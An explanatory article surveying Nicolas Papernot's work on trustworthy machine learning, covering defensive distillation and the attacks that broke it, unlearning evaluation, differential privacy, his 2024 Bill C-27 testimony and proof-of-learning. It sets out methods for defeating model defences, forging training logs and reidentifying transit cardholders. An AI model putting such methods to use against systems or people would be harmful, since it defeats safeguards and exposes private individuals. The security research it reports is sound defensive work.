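# Nicolas Papernot's views on trustworthy machine learning

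## Papernot's idea of trustworthiness and the defeat of his own defence

Nicolas Papernot is a computer scientist who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. He studies how systems that learn from data behave under attack, and how much they reveal about the people whose data they learned from. His homepage lists posts at the University of Toronto, in computer engineering, computer science and law, and at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city. He also co-directs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. He took his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University with Patrick McDaniel, his co-author on much of the early work below, then spent a year at Google Brain, and he still spends time at Google DeepMind. He co-founded the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning and co-chaired its programme in 2023 and 2024.

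Trustworthy machine learning here means machine learning whose makers can justify its security, privacy, fairness and reliability to the people who depend on it. *Our mission*, the statement of purpose of Papernot's laboratory, CleverHans, says that society must be able both to trust these systems and to hold them to account. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model, for instance after a patient withdraws consent. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of an analysis.

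### The 2020 talks and the principles behind them

Papernot (2020) stated his position most briefly in the abstract of *What Does It Mean for Machine Learning to Be Trustworthy?*, a talk he gave in January 2020 at Enigma, a security conference. He wrote that machine learning has a large attack surface. An attacker can poison the training data, manipulate predictions with adversarial examples, or exploit a finished model to extract sensitive information about its training data. He attributed this largely to algorithm designers not considering security. Because organisations were still adopting the technology, he thought researchers had a rare chance to fix it before wide deployment. But he said that designing secure machine learning requires a solid understanding of what legitimate model behaviour should look like.

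Wright (2020) gives a second-hand account of the main argument in *Research summary*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute about a 33-minute recorded talk Papernot gave under the same title. On robustness, Wright relates a comparison with burglary in which a householder locks the door, a bear comes through the window, the householder locks the window, and a hawk comes down the chimney. Traditional computer security has gone much like this, and Papernot's group wanted to know whether machine learning could do better. One known approach forces a model to give a constant answer within a small ball around each input. Wright says that this makes the model excessively invariant, and that the group hoped to catch attackers by the way they exploit that invariance.

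On privacy, Wright describes a method from Papernot's group that splits the training data among separate "teacher" models, has them vote on each answer and adds noise to the result. Each person's data reaches only one teacher, so it can hardly change the vote. Admission control means deciding, each time the model is used, whether to release its prediction. At every layer of the network, the group's technique finds the training examples that the model represents most similarly to the new input. If their labels disagree, the prediction has little support and the system can abstain. Model governance covers what happens when people ask for their data to be deleted. The group concluded that differential privacy probably did not make unlearning unnecessary, since a person's data would still have influenced every later step of training. They proposed dividing the data into shards and training a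 model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one model.

In October 2020, Papernot gave a talk at the University of Wisconsin titled *What does it mean for ML to be trustworthy?* In the abstract, he names three directions for research. The first is verification and admission control. The second is reliable records of compromise, so that defenders can find out how far attackers have got. The third is formal definitions of security and privacy that align with ordinary machine learning goals such as generalisation (good performance on new data).

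He had set out this programme in nearly the same words two years earlier, in a keynote. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) went through ten design principles for secure computer systems by Saltzer and Schroeder and asked what each would require of a system that learns. His example is a medical insurer's model with three possible outputs: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If it receives the records of somebody who is merely nearsighted, it must still pick one of the three, because nothing checks whether the input belongs there. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the system would withhold answers it has little confidence in. During training, the same principle would have a system that learns continuously try each update in a sandbox and discard it if performance on held-back data shifts too much. Complete mediation,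 the rule that a system should check every access, means controlling who queries the model and where its data comes from. The principle of open design rules out relying on secrecy, and here he cited defences that merely hide information from the attacker, a kind he had built himself.

### Threat models

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), defines a system's security relative to the goals and capabilities of the attackers its designers mean it to withstand. The threat model describes these attackers. An attacker's goal may be to learn something confidential about the model or its data, to make the model produce an output of their choosing, or to stop it from being useful to anyone. Their knowledge ranges from "white box", where they have inside information such as the model's parameters, to "black box", where they can only send queries and see the answers.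 Their capability is what they can do or change, and whether they can do so during training or once the model is in use.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) mentions a forger who alters the handwritten digits on a cheque so that a bank's neural network reads a larger sum. The paper assumes an attacker who fits this example well. The forger wants the network to read a particular wrong digit, which is harder to achieve than any wrong digit. They have access to the trained network or can build a working imitation of it. They can change up to 112 pixels of a digit, about a seventh of the image, because the researchers thought people would notice larger changes. They act only after training and cannot influence the training data.

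### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and three co-authors set out to stop this attacker. They adapted distillation, an existing way of compressing models in which a small network learns to imitate the probabilities that a large one produces. They kept both networks the same size and used distillation to make the second one less sensitive to small changes in its input.

A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit and written $z_i$. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

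$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\exp(z_1/T) + \dots + \exp(z_N/T)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, $N$ is the number of classes and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A high temperature moves each probability towards $1/N$, while a low one puts nearly all the probability on the most likely class.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, say 100, on ordinary labels. That network relabels the training images with its probabilities, so a badly written 7 might be labelled "0.6 seven, 0.4 one". The defender trains a second network with the same architecture on these softer labels at the same temperature, then sets the temperature back to 1 before deploying it.

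Most attacks use the gradient to calculate how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, then alter the pixels that affect it most. Papernot and colleagues differentiated the softmax and found a factor of $1/T$, so for fixed logits a higher temperature $T$ means a smaller gradient. They supposed that this low sensitivity would remain in the network's weights after they lowered the temperature, but wrote that the idea needed further formal analysis.

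The defence's test results looked excellent. Papernot and his co-authors took 100 images from each of two standard collections and tried to push each image into each of the nine wrong classes, using their own saliency-map attack, which changes a few influential pixels by a large amount. At $T=100$ the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 test photographs, compared with 8 without the defence. In hindsight these tiny gradients were a warning, because $10^{-40}$ is close to the smallest quantity that the 32-bit arithmetic they used can hold.

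### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

In July 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the gradients had vanished. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured an average magnitude of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature is set back to 1, these large logits make the softmax outputs practically 1 and 0, and the gradient rounds to zero. The attacker can no longer use the gradient to find adversarial examples, but they all still exist.

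Carlini and Wagner repaired Papernot's own attack by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and making two other small changes. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digit images against the distilled network, altering 36.4 pixels on average, far below the limit of 112. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner granted that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation gave any protection.

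That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence at $T=100$ cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method, a low-compute attack that nudges every pixel once, from 88.03% to under 1.5%. They did not mention the Berkeley note. The defence had now withstood two standard attacks, but this did not show that it could withstand an attacker who knew about it.

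In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence completely. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presents three attacks, each of which minimises a different measure of change to the image: the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance, or the largest change to any single pixel. The attacks use differences between logits, which do not vanish as the probabilities do. All three succeeded against distilled networks on every image tried, both digits and photographs. For digits, the defence raised the average number of pixels an attacker had to change from 16 to 19. The largest change needed to any single pixel rose on average from 0.16 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 turns a black pixel white.

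Carlini and Wagner also reran the temperature experiment. Higher temperatures still appeared to help against the old attack, but against the new Euclidean one the correlation between temperature and the distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, effectively zero. A second attack did not need the defended network's gradients. They made examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence and fed them to the distilled one, and when the confidence was set high enough, all of them fooled it. The fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after they rescaled the logits, and they said they could not explain why. The July measurement by Papernot and McDaniel therefore stands, though it may not count for much. Carlini and Wagner thank Papernot in their acknowledgements for discussing the implementation with them.

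The threat model in the 2015 paper was sound. It gave the attacker access to the network, and Carlini and Wagner assumed no more than that. But the test was inadequate, because it used one existing attack to represent everything such an attacker could do. The alternative, which researchers now call adaptive evaluation, is to test a defence against an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack for it.

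### What Papernot concluded

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) conceded that attackers could now evade the defence. They named two failures: adversarial examples made for an undefended model also fooled the defended one, and the defence destroyed gradients without reducing the model's errors. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network classifies each training image 20 times with some of its neurons switched off at random, and the spread of its answers measures its uncertainty. The second network has an extra "outlier" class, and its training labels assign more probability to that class the less certain the first network was.

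The new version scored 97.28% on unaltered images of digits, against 98.41% for an undefended network, and it handled many small perturbations from attacks that had fooled the undefended network more than 90% of the time. The optimisation attack that Carlini and Wagner had introduced could still sometimes evade it. The two authors tested on one dataset and rightly called their evaluation preliminary. They attacked the defended network both directly and through imitations of it, which was a clear improvement on the 2015 evaluation. But they used only existing attacks and did not design one with the outlier class in mind.

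Papernot's more lasting response came in essays he wrote with Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher then at OpenAI, for the blog of CleverHans, their open-source library of attacks and defences. The first, *Breaking things is easy* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2016), described machine learning as a technology that works but is easy to break. The second, *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017), addressed the failure of defensive distillation through a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier reports "airplane" where it used to report "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". Small changes to the image no longer change the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Yet every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it. An attacker can train a substitute model that does have gradients, find adversarial examples for it and use them against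 the original classifier. Goodfellow and Papernot called this gradient masking. They listed defensive distillation among the techniques that do it by accident, alongside adversarial training, which was partly Goodfellow's own work. They described most proposed defences as a game of "whack-a-mole" because they closed some vulnerabilities and left others open.

By June, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) had a general argument that testing alone cannot establish security. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* defines testing as trying a system under various conditions and watching for faults, and verification as producing a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. Finding $n$ failures in testing shows that there are at least $n$, but security requires assurance that there are at most $n$, which no amount of testing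 can provide. They acknowledged that verification was far off. The earliest system they cited handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. Later ones handled larger networks, but could only check that a model's answer stays constant in a small region around one chosen input, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs that matter. They allowed that a verification system might never exist.

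Recommending their library in the same essay, the two wrote that if a defence scores well against one of its attacks, "the test conclusively shows that the defense is strong". This contradicts their argument a few paragraphs earlier, and distillation is the counterexample. Carlini and Wagner had tried the library's copy of the saliency-map attack on distilled networks, and it failed, although their own attacks broke the same networks every time. A shared library rules out errors from badly programmed attacks, but withstanding a list of known attacks doesn't guarantee that a defence is strong.

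### The same demand applied to unlearning

Papernot has since applied this standard to privacy, in work with colleagues at Google DeepMind. Exact unlearning, such as the shard method, guarantees that the deleted data has no influence left, but it often takes a lot of computation. Inexact unlearning adjusts the trained model with less computation but offers no such guarantee, so its designers rely on tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) examined whether those tests were adequate in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*. Papernot was the last of the paper's five authors, and it appeared in 2025 at the conference he had co-founded.

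The usual test of unlearning gives an attacker a model and an example. The attacker must say whether the model learned the example and then unlearned it, or never saw it. If unlearning worked perfectly, the attacker can do no better than chance. Earlier studies mostly used an attacker with one decision rule for all examples. Hayes and colleagues built one with a separate rule for each example, because some images are much harder to learn, and to forget, than others.

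This took a great deal of computing. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and had each one unlearn 40 different random selections of 200 images, which gave 10,240 models for every unlearning method. Half of these served as practice material for the attacker. For each image the attacker gathered 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it, and fitted a bell curve to each group's confidence in the correct label. Given a new model with confidence score $o$, the probability that it once trained on the image is then

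$$p = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu,\sigma^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu,\sigma^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at $o$, the first curve belongs to the "unlearned" group and the one with hats to the "never seen" group. Above one half, the attacker guesses that the image was in the training data.

Before any unlearning, both kinds of attacker guessed correctly more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the conventional attacker's accuracy fell below 55%, close to chance, and a developer who ran only that test could have concluded that unlearning had worked. The stronger attacker could still easily tell many unlearned models from retrained ones. With the same two methods, more than half of the training examples that nobody had asked to delete leaked more after unlearning than before, which an average over the deleted images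 would not have shown.

In 2016, a weak attack was taken to represent the whole class of attackers. The same pattern appeared in 2025, when researchers designed attacks specifically for published defences of language models and broke many that had done well against standard attacks.

### Ordinary use and the worst case

Most people who use a model are not attacking it, and a system can fail a test against the strongest possible attacker yet still serve its users well. Papernot has accepted much of this. He and Goodfellow agreed that testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough for traditional applications, and asked for verification only where someone wants a security guarantee. In his 2018 keynote, Papernot cited the computer scientist Butler Lampson's observation that no real system is perfectly secure, and that practical security means weighing the cost of protection against the cost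 of recovering from an attack. He complained that most recent research no longer accounted for what an attack costs the attacker. He noted that there is little sense in a CAPTCHA that defeats every machine when people will solve CAPTCHAs in bulk for very little money.

A model can easily perform well on average and badly in the worst case. Papernot and colleagues observed in their survey that a model could in principle reach 100% accuracy while being wrong about many inputs that practically never appear in ordinary data. Attackers look for these inputs, though ordinary users will not encounter them.

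Whether an average score is enough depends largely on what the developer has promised. A translation service that advertises good translations can support that claim with its average score. But a hospital that tells a former patient that a model no longer reflects their records has made a promise to one person, and an average over 200 people cannot support it. Hayes and colleagues admitted that their attacker, who knows the training procedure and has access to the underlying data, may be unrealistic in most settings, but replied that privacy is generally a worst-case property. That seems right for the hospital's promise, though it still leaves the hospital without an estimate of how likely a leak is, which it would need to decide how much accuracy or money to give up.

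The objection is stronger against how researchers define the worst case. Nearly all the numbers above depend on a measure of how far an attacker may alter a picture, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. Papernot complained in 2018 that limits of this kind only make sense for images, and that the field had paid too much attention to images. If the excessive invariance that Wright reports is real, training a model to satisfy such a measure can also make it fail to respond to changes that should alter its answer.

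## Privacy law and AI regulation: his 2024 testimony to Canada's Parliament

On 31 January 2024, Papernot presented this worst-case view of privacy to the House of Commons industry committee, which was studying Bill C-27. The bill combined a new privacy act for businesses with Canada's first attempt at an AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Papernot appeared as an individual, gave a short statement in English and French, and took questions alongside two other witnesses. He said that his privacy arguments came out of discussions with his colleagues Lisa Austin, David Lie and Aleksandar Nikolov, according to the official transcript (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 107*, 2024).

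### De-identification and the Victoria transit data

The privacy half of the bill relied on de-identification, which means removing or replacing names and other identifiers in a dataset. For example, organisations could disclose de-identified personal information to certain other bodies for "socially beneficial purposes". Papernot told the committee that de-identification "creates a false sense of security", because algorithms can still find patterns in data after someone has tried to hide them.

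His example came from Australia, where in 2018 the state of Victoria's transit agency gave a data science competition three years of records from its Myki smart cards, about 1.8 billion taps on 15 million cards. The agency had replaced each card's number, but all the trips on one card still carried the same new number. In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019) describe how they identified cardholders anyway. One of Rubinstein's boarding times, exact to the second, matched 48 cards, and adding a second boarding time left only his. They then looked for an acquaintance who had once caught the same tram as Culnane after a seminar. Four cards fitted that evening. Two were concession cards and one had almost no other trips, so the last was his, which gave them his travel history. They also found a state politician's card using his tweets about trains.

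Papernot's summary for the committee was accurate except that he called the replacement numbers random. Culnane and colleagues found gaps in them that random numbers would not have. This did not affect the attack, which relied on the trips. The transit agency also called the numbers random and insisted that they had made its passengers anonymous. The state's deputy privacy commissioner rejected that defence and found a serious breach of privacy law, according to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Disclosure of myki travel information* (2019).

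Papernot proposed that the law protect people through the way organisations analyse data, and stop requiring them to alter the data. He had made the case at more length in *To guarantee privacy, focus on the algorithms, not the data* (Nikolov and Papernot, 2021), an essay about Bill C-11, a predecessor of C-27. He and Nikolov argue that nobody can tell whether a dataset is safe by looking at it, because that depends on what an attacker already knows. The attacker might be a former colleague who knows which tram you took. The publisher therefore has to guess what an attacker knows.

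Publishing only totals can still reveal private information about individuals. Nikolov and Papernot imagine someone asking how many computer science professors at Toronto smoke, then how many of those not born in Bulgaria smoke. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether one of the two authors smokes. Trained models can leak such information too, because they tend to be more accurate on records from their training data. If a hospital's model predicts correctly for a patient, that is some evidence that the patient's record was in the training data, and therefore that the patient may have had the condition the data covers.

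Papernot and his colleagues turned this into a legal proposal in a second essay, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why we should regulate information about persons, not “personal information”*. They compare careless data processing to speeding, which the law forbids even when the driver hits nobody. Their proposed law would cover all information relating to individuals or groups, and everyone who processes it would have to take reasonable steps to reduce privacy risks. Whether a person is identifiable would affect only particular duties, such as obtaining consent. The essay is milder than the testimony because it accepts modifying the data as a safeguard, alongside private analysis and controlled access, whereas in Ottawa Papernot said the reasoning behind modifying data was invalid.

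### Differential privacy and PATE

The alternative he recommended to the committee was differential privacy. Formally, a randomised analysis $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and every set $S$ of possible outputs. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases where the first limit fails.

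Suppose δ=0 and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that you are in the data. Seeing the output can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=1$ the odds can rise from 1:1 to about 2.7:1, a belief of about 73%. At $\varepsilon=8$ they can reach 2,981:1, a belief of over 99.9%. These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less, but at $\varepsilon=8$ the formula alone guarantees you very little privacy against an observer who starts at 50%.

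The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to add noise. In the example of the smoking professors, Nikolov and Papernot suggest flipping some coins for each count and adding the number of tails to it. Subtracting one total from the other then gives mostly noise, but each total is still roughly right. The guarantee comes from the procedure, so it holds whatever else the attacker knows.

Papernot's best-known contribution is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), the method of noisy voting among "teacher" models that Wright describes. He introduced it in 2016 with Goodfellow and three other co-authors. Papernot and Goodfellow (2018) give the motive in *Privacy and machine learning*: a diagnostic model should not memorise the medical histories of individual patients. Every answer from the teachers uses up some privacy, though only a little when nearly all of them agree, so they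 cannot serve the public indefinitely. Instead, they label a limited number of public examples, a "student" model learns from those labels, and only the student goes into use.

On handwritten digits, the student scored 98.00% at $\varepsilon=2.04$, compared with 99.18% for a model trained without privacy protections. On photographs of house numbers, it scored 90.66%, compared with 92.80% without privacy protections, but this was at $\varepsilon=8.19$, where the ceiling is again above 99.9%.

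### Whether data can always be reidentified

Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois member, asked whether the law should leave room for future methods of anonymising data. Papernot answered, in the official translation from French, that anonymising data is impossible because "it can always be reidentified, which has been scientifically proven".

That is stronger than the evidence. The main theorem, which Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003, applies only when someone gets sufficiently accurate answers to sufficiently many different counting questions. That person can then reconstruct most of the dataset, even if the answers contain some noise. A publisher can prevent this by answering fewer questions or adding more noise, which is how differential privacy works. Culnane and colleagues cite an attack by the US Census Bureau on its own 2010 statistics that confirmed reconstructed personal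 details for 17% of the population, which is alarming but far from everyone.

Culnane and colleagues make the narrower claim that de-identifying detailed records about individuals does not work unless it destroys much of their value. Their measurements support this. Using one week of Myki data, they found that even with boarding times rounded to the nearest five minutes, someone who knew the times and locations of two trips could single out more than 60% of cards. Someone who knew only the day and location of three trips could single out almost 30%. In 2021 Nikolov and Papernot had also been more careful, writing that it is hard, "if not impossible", to decide whether a given dataset is safe. That claim is enough for a legislator, because a law that relies on de-identification needs somebody who can certify that it worked.

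Defenders of de-identification reply that the famous failures involved data that nobody had de-identified properly. Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 attacks in 2011. On average the attackers reidentified about a quarter of the records, but mostly in small studies of data that did not meet existing standards. In the one attack on health data that met them, the success rate was 0.013%. The Victoria data fit this pattern, since Culnane and colleagues saw little sign of any protection beyond the new card numbers. But a low success rate shows only that one attack failed, and defensive distillation also did well until somebody designed an attack for it.

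The bill's limits on access are a better defence. Victoria put its records online for anyone to download, whereas C-27 allowed disclosure for socially beneficial purposes mainly to public bodies and generally prohibited organisations from reidentifying de-identified data. François Joli-Coeur, a privacy lawyer, supported this use of de-identified data in his evidence on the bill, reproduced on openparliament.ca. The bill's definition of de-identification also stated that a risk of identification remained. Papernot's example is therefore stronger evidence against open publication than against the controlled sharing the bill allowed. Culnane and colleagues argue, however, that outsiders could expose the Victorian mistake only because the data were public, and that nobody can check when an organisation shares data privately. Papernot raised another objection before the committee, that every new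 data leak adds to what an attacker can match against a de-identified file.

He also said that AI could automate reidentification for a large portion of the people in a dataset. He gave no example, and the Victorian researchers had not needed AI. But Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer attributes such as home city and income from people's Reddit comments, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess. Knowing someone's city does not reveal their name, but it makes the name much easier to find.

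### What differential privacy costs

Papernot told the committee that differential privacy would have protected the colleague on the tram. It probably would have, but the competition would have received a very different dataset. The neighbouring state of New South Wales published only the number of taps at each place in each quarter of an hour, with noise added. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Privacy Assessment of De-identified Opal Data*, put the remaining risk for individuals at about two in a million. But nobody could use those data to follow a journey from one stop to another, and much of the Victorian release's appeal was that it let people study journeys.

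The noise needed also depends on what counts as one person's data. The essay *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* distinguishes protecting a single training example from protecting everything a user contributes, which is stronger and harder to provide. The average Myki card had about 119 taps, so with the simplest method, hiding a whole card takes about 119 times as much noise as hiding one tap. But protecting only single taps would have done little for someone whose former partner knew their routine.

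Someone must also choose $\varepsilon$, because the mathematics does not determine its value. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau used 17.14 for its statistics on people. Under the simple formula, that allows the odds to grow by a factor of nearly 28 million. The bureau spread this budget over many statistics, and the real leakage is presumably far smaller, but the formula alone does not prove it. Papernot did not mention $\varepsilon$ in his testimony, although he wrote in his 2021 essay that the level of protection is adjustable. A law that required differential privacy without setting $\varepsilon$ would leave the most important decision to the organisation holding the data.

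Privacy guarantees still greatly reduce the performance of language models. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with $\varepsilon\le 2$. Google detected no memorisation of the training text in its tests, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its guarantee covers single passages of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so a fact that appears in many passages has weaker protection. Developers can more easily take a model already trained on the public web and adapt it to sensitive records with a privacy guarantee, but this doesn't protect the people whose details were on the web.

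### His advice on regulating AI

Papernot thought that the original text of the AI act was ambiguous about what counted as an AI system or a "high-impact" one, and that the government's November 2023 amendments were moving it in the right direction. His main complaint was that the act neglected how developers select and prepare training data. He said that systems trained on the output of earlier systems perform poorly, like "the photocopy of a photocopy", and that this can most harm groups already at risk from biased AI.

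Researchers call this model collapse, and Papernot co-wrote the best-known paper on it, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* six months after the hearing. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

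A bell curve illustrates why this happens. Suppose one is fitted to $M$ data points, another is fitted to $M$ new points drawn from the first, and so on. With the standard estimate, each round multiplies the variance by $1-1/M$ on average. With 100 points, only about 37% of it remains after 100 rounds. Rare cases disappear first, and later models cannot recover them. This is why he worried about minorities, a problem he said his laboratory was then studying. Later in 2024, Sierra Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot reported that such feedback loops can reduce fairness and the representation of minorities even when the original dataset is unbiased.

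In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that collapse experiments usually discard the old data at each step. In a simple regression model, the error then grows in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation instead adds its output to the existing data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model. They saw the same contrast in language and image models. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found only minor degradation when they kept a tenth of the original data. Papernot's warning to the committee did not mention this condition. His recommendation still holds, since a developer who wants to keep real data has to know which data are real, and that requires curation.

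Viviane Lapointe, a Liberal member, asked how AI might affect control of the financial markets. Papernot said that he had no expertise in markets, but that people would need some explanation of how these systems make predictions, and that providing one was a very difficult open problem. He feared something like greenwashing, where a company could offer a justification that has little to do with how its system reached a prediction, and use it to claim that the system is unbiased.

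Asked how the law could keep up with such harms, Papernot pointed to the aerospace industry's thorough process for reporting errors that occur in service. He said AI had no clear protocol of this kind, and that with one, engineers could look for fixes and legislators could support them. Andrew Clement, another witness, cautioned that everybody knows when a plane crashes, but the failures of a digital system are scattered among many people and hard to analyse. This seems a good reason to want a reporting system, though such a system would probably miss a lot. Papernot left its design to the committee, including who would have to report and to whom.

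Brad Vis, a Conservative, asked whether a minister or commissioner should be able to ban harmful systems. Papernot said it was more important to support responsible AI than to focus too much on penalties, because AI has socially beneficial uses and openness in science has made AI more responsible. He did not say whether he would support a ban. He had said earlier that the Vector Institute's private sponsors, often small companies, saw many penalties in the bill and wanted clarity about how to manage the risk. He also asked for more research funding and warned that the law would have no effect if Canada had no AI ecosystem left to regulate. Supporting responsible AI is compatible with penalties, and a reporting system would probably need them for companies that hide their errors.

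He declined to give an opinion on several subjects. He said he lacked the expertise to judge who should settle copyright disputes over training data, but that nobody could yet trace a model's prediction back to the data behind it. He would not suggest new wording for the rules on high-impact systems, but warned against completely deregulating the rest, since the output of one system can influence others. He did not want to say where research money should come from. When a member asked whether the bill protected women from deepfakes, he told the committee to ask the people affected. But he said the bill as a whole was inadequate in its current form and that Parliament could improve it.

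### Canadian law after C-27

Parliament never passed Bill C-27, which died when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. On 15 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-36, its third attempt at privacy reform. The new bill has no equivalent of C-27's AI act, as the law firm Gowling WLG notes in *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The government now prefers narrower laws for AI risks. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* gives the example of Bill C-34, which would impose safety duties on social media platforms and chatbot services.

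Bill C-36 keeps the approach to privacy that Papernot criticised. MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada’s proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations* explains that the law would still protect de-identified data but not irreversibly anonymised data, although by Papernot's 2024 account no data fits that second category. Organisations could also use de-identified data for internal research without consent, subject to conditions, according to Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm*. Penalties, which he wanted Parliament to dwell on less, would reach $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the likely start of the new regime at about 2030. In September 2026 the bill's fate still depended on the autumn session, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament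 returns* (2026). Until Parliament passes a replacement, Canadian businesses remain under the federal privacy law that took effect in 2001.

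## Proving claims about a model: proof-of-learning and verifiable AI treaties

A law or treaty on AI only works if somebody can check what developers report about their models. Developers usually keep their models and training data secret, and a regulator rarely has the staff or computers to test them all. AI2050, a fellowship programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, chose Papernot as a fellow in 2023 to work on this problem. According to his AI2050 profile, auditing "remains out of reach at the scale needed to regulate AI internationally", and his project is meant to lay the foundations for "verifiable AI treaties". These treaties would rest on verifiable claims, which are statements about a model or its training that an outsider can check without trusting the developer.

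In a 2025 interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Papernot said it was unrealistic to trust whoever makes a model, and equally unsatisfying to leave the evaluation to an agency, which would need expertise in every field that uses AI. He compared the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars cut their emissions during tests and raised them again afterwards. A dishonest AI company could do something similar, and an honest one might be punished for a true claim that the regulator couldn't confirm. He proposed that the company produce cryptographic "certificates of good behavior", which regulators could trust without doing all the work themselves. At a webinar in February 2025, he said that cryptography can make the developer bear the cost of testing and monitoring, rather than the regulator and the public, according to a paraphrase in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build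 community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025).

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), with Papernot as last author, describes an early scheme from his group for proving that one has trained a model. The scheme uses very little cryptography. It was intended for ownership disputes and outsourced training, but a developer could show the same evidence to a regulator.

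A neural network learns in thousands of small steps, each of which adjusts its weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. In proof-of-learning, the trainer keeps a log of the weights after every $k$ steps, the examples in each batch, a cryptographic fingerprint of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer then encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and can have it timestamped. The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random or come with a proof of their own, since otherwise a thief could start from a stolen model and claim a lucky initialisation. Next, the verifier loads some logged weights $W_t$, repeats the following $k$ steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts if

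$$d(W'_{t+k},\,W_{t+k})\le\tau$$

where $d$ is a distance between two sets of weights and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

The verifier needs the tolerance because computers introduce small random differences during training, and these accumulate. Jia and colleagues repeated a training run of 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and the same batches. The final copy was more than 95% as far from the original as an independently trained model was. Over a single step, the difference was only about 0.1% of that distance, so the verifier has to check short stretches of training.

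This forces a choice between storage and computing. The run made 200 passes through the data, with 390 steps in each. A trainer who saves the weights ten times per pass must keep 2,000 copies, which would fill 52 terabytes for a model with 13 billion parameters at two bytes each. A verifier who checks one stretch between saves per pass repeats a tenth of the training. Saving once per pass, as many developers already do, would add no storage, but the verifier would then have to repeat the whole run to check one stretch per pass. The verifier also needs to see the training data for the stretches it repeats.

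A valid proof-of-learning would show that a model's weights came from the stated computation on the stated data, but not that the model was fair, private or safe. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) presents proof-of-learning as a possible way for developers to prove how much computing they have used.

### The attacks and the group's reply

The scheme is secure only if someone who has the final weights and the data can't forge a passing log with less work than training takes. Jia and colleagues tried several kinds of forgery, such as joining the logs of two honest runs, which left one very large jump between them. A verifier who picked steps at random would probably miss the jump, so theirs checks the largest updates first. They also argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much work as training, but they had no proof and called this a conjecture.

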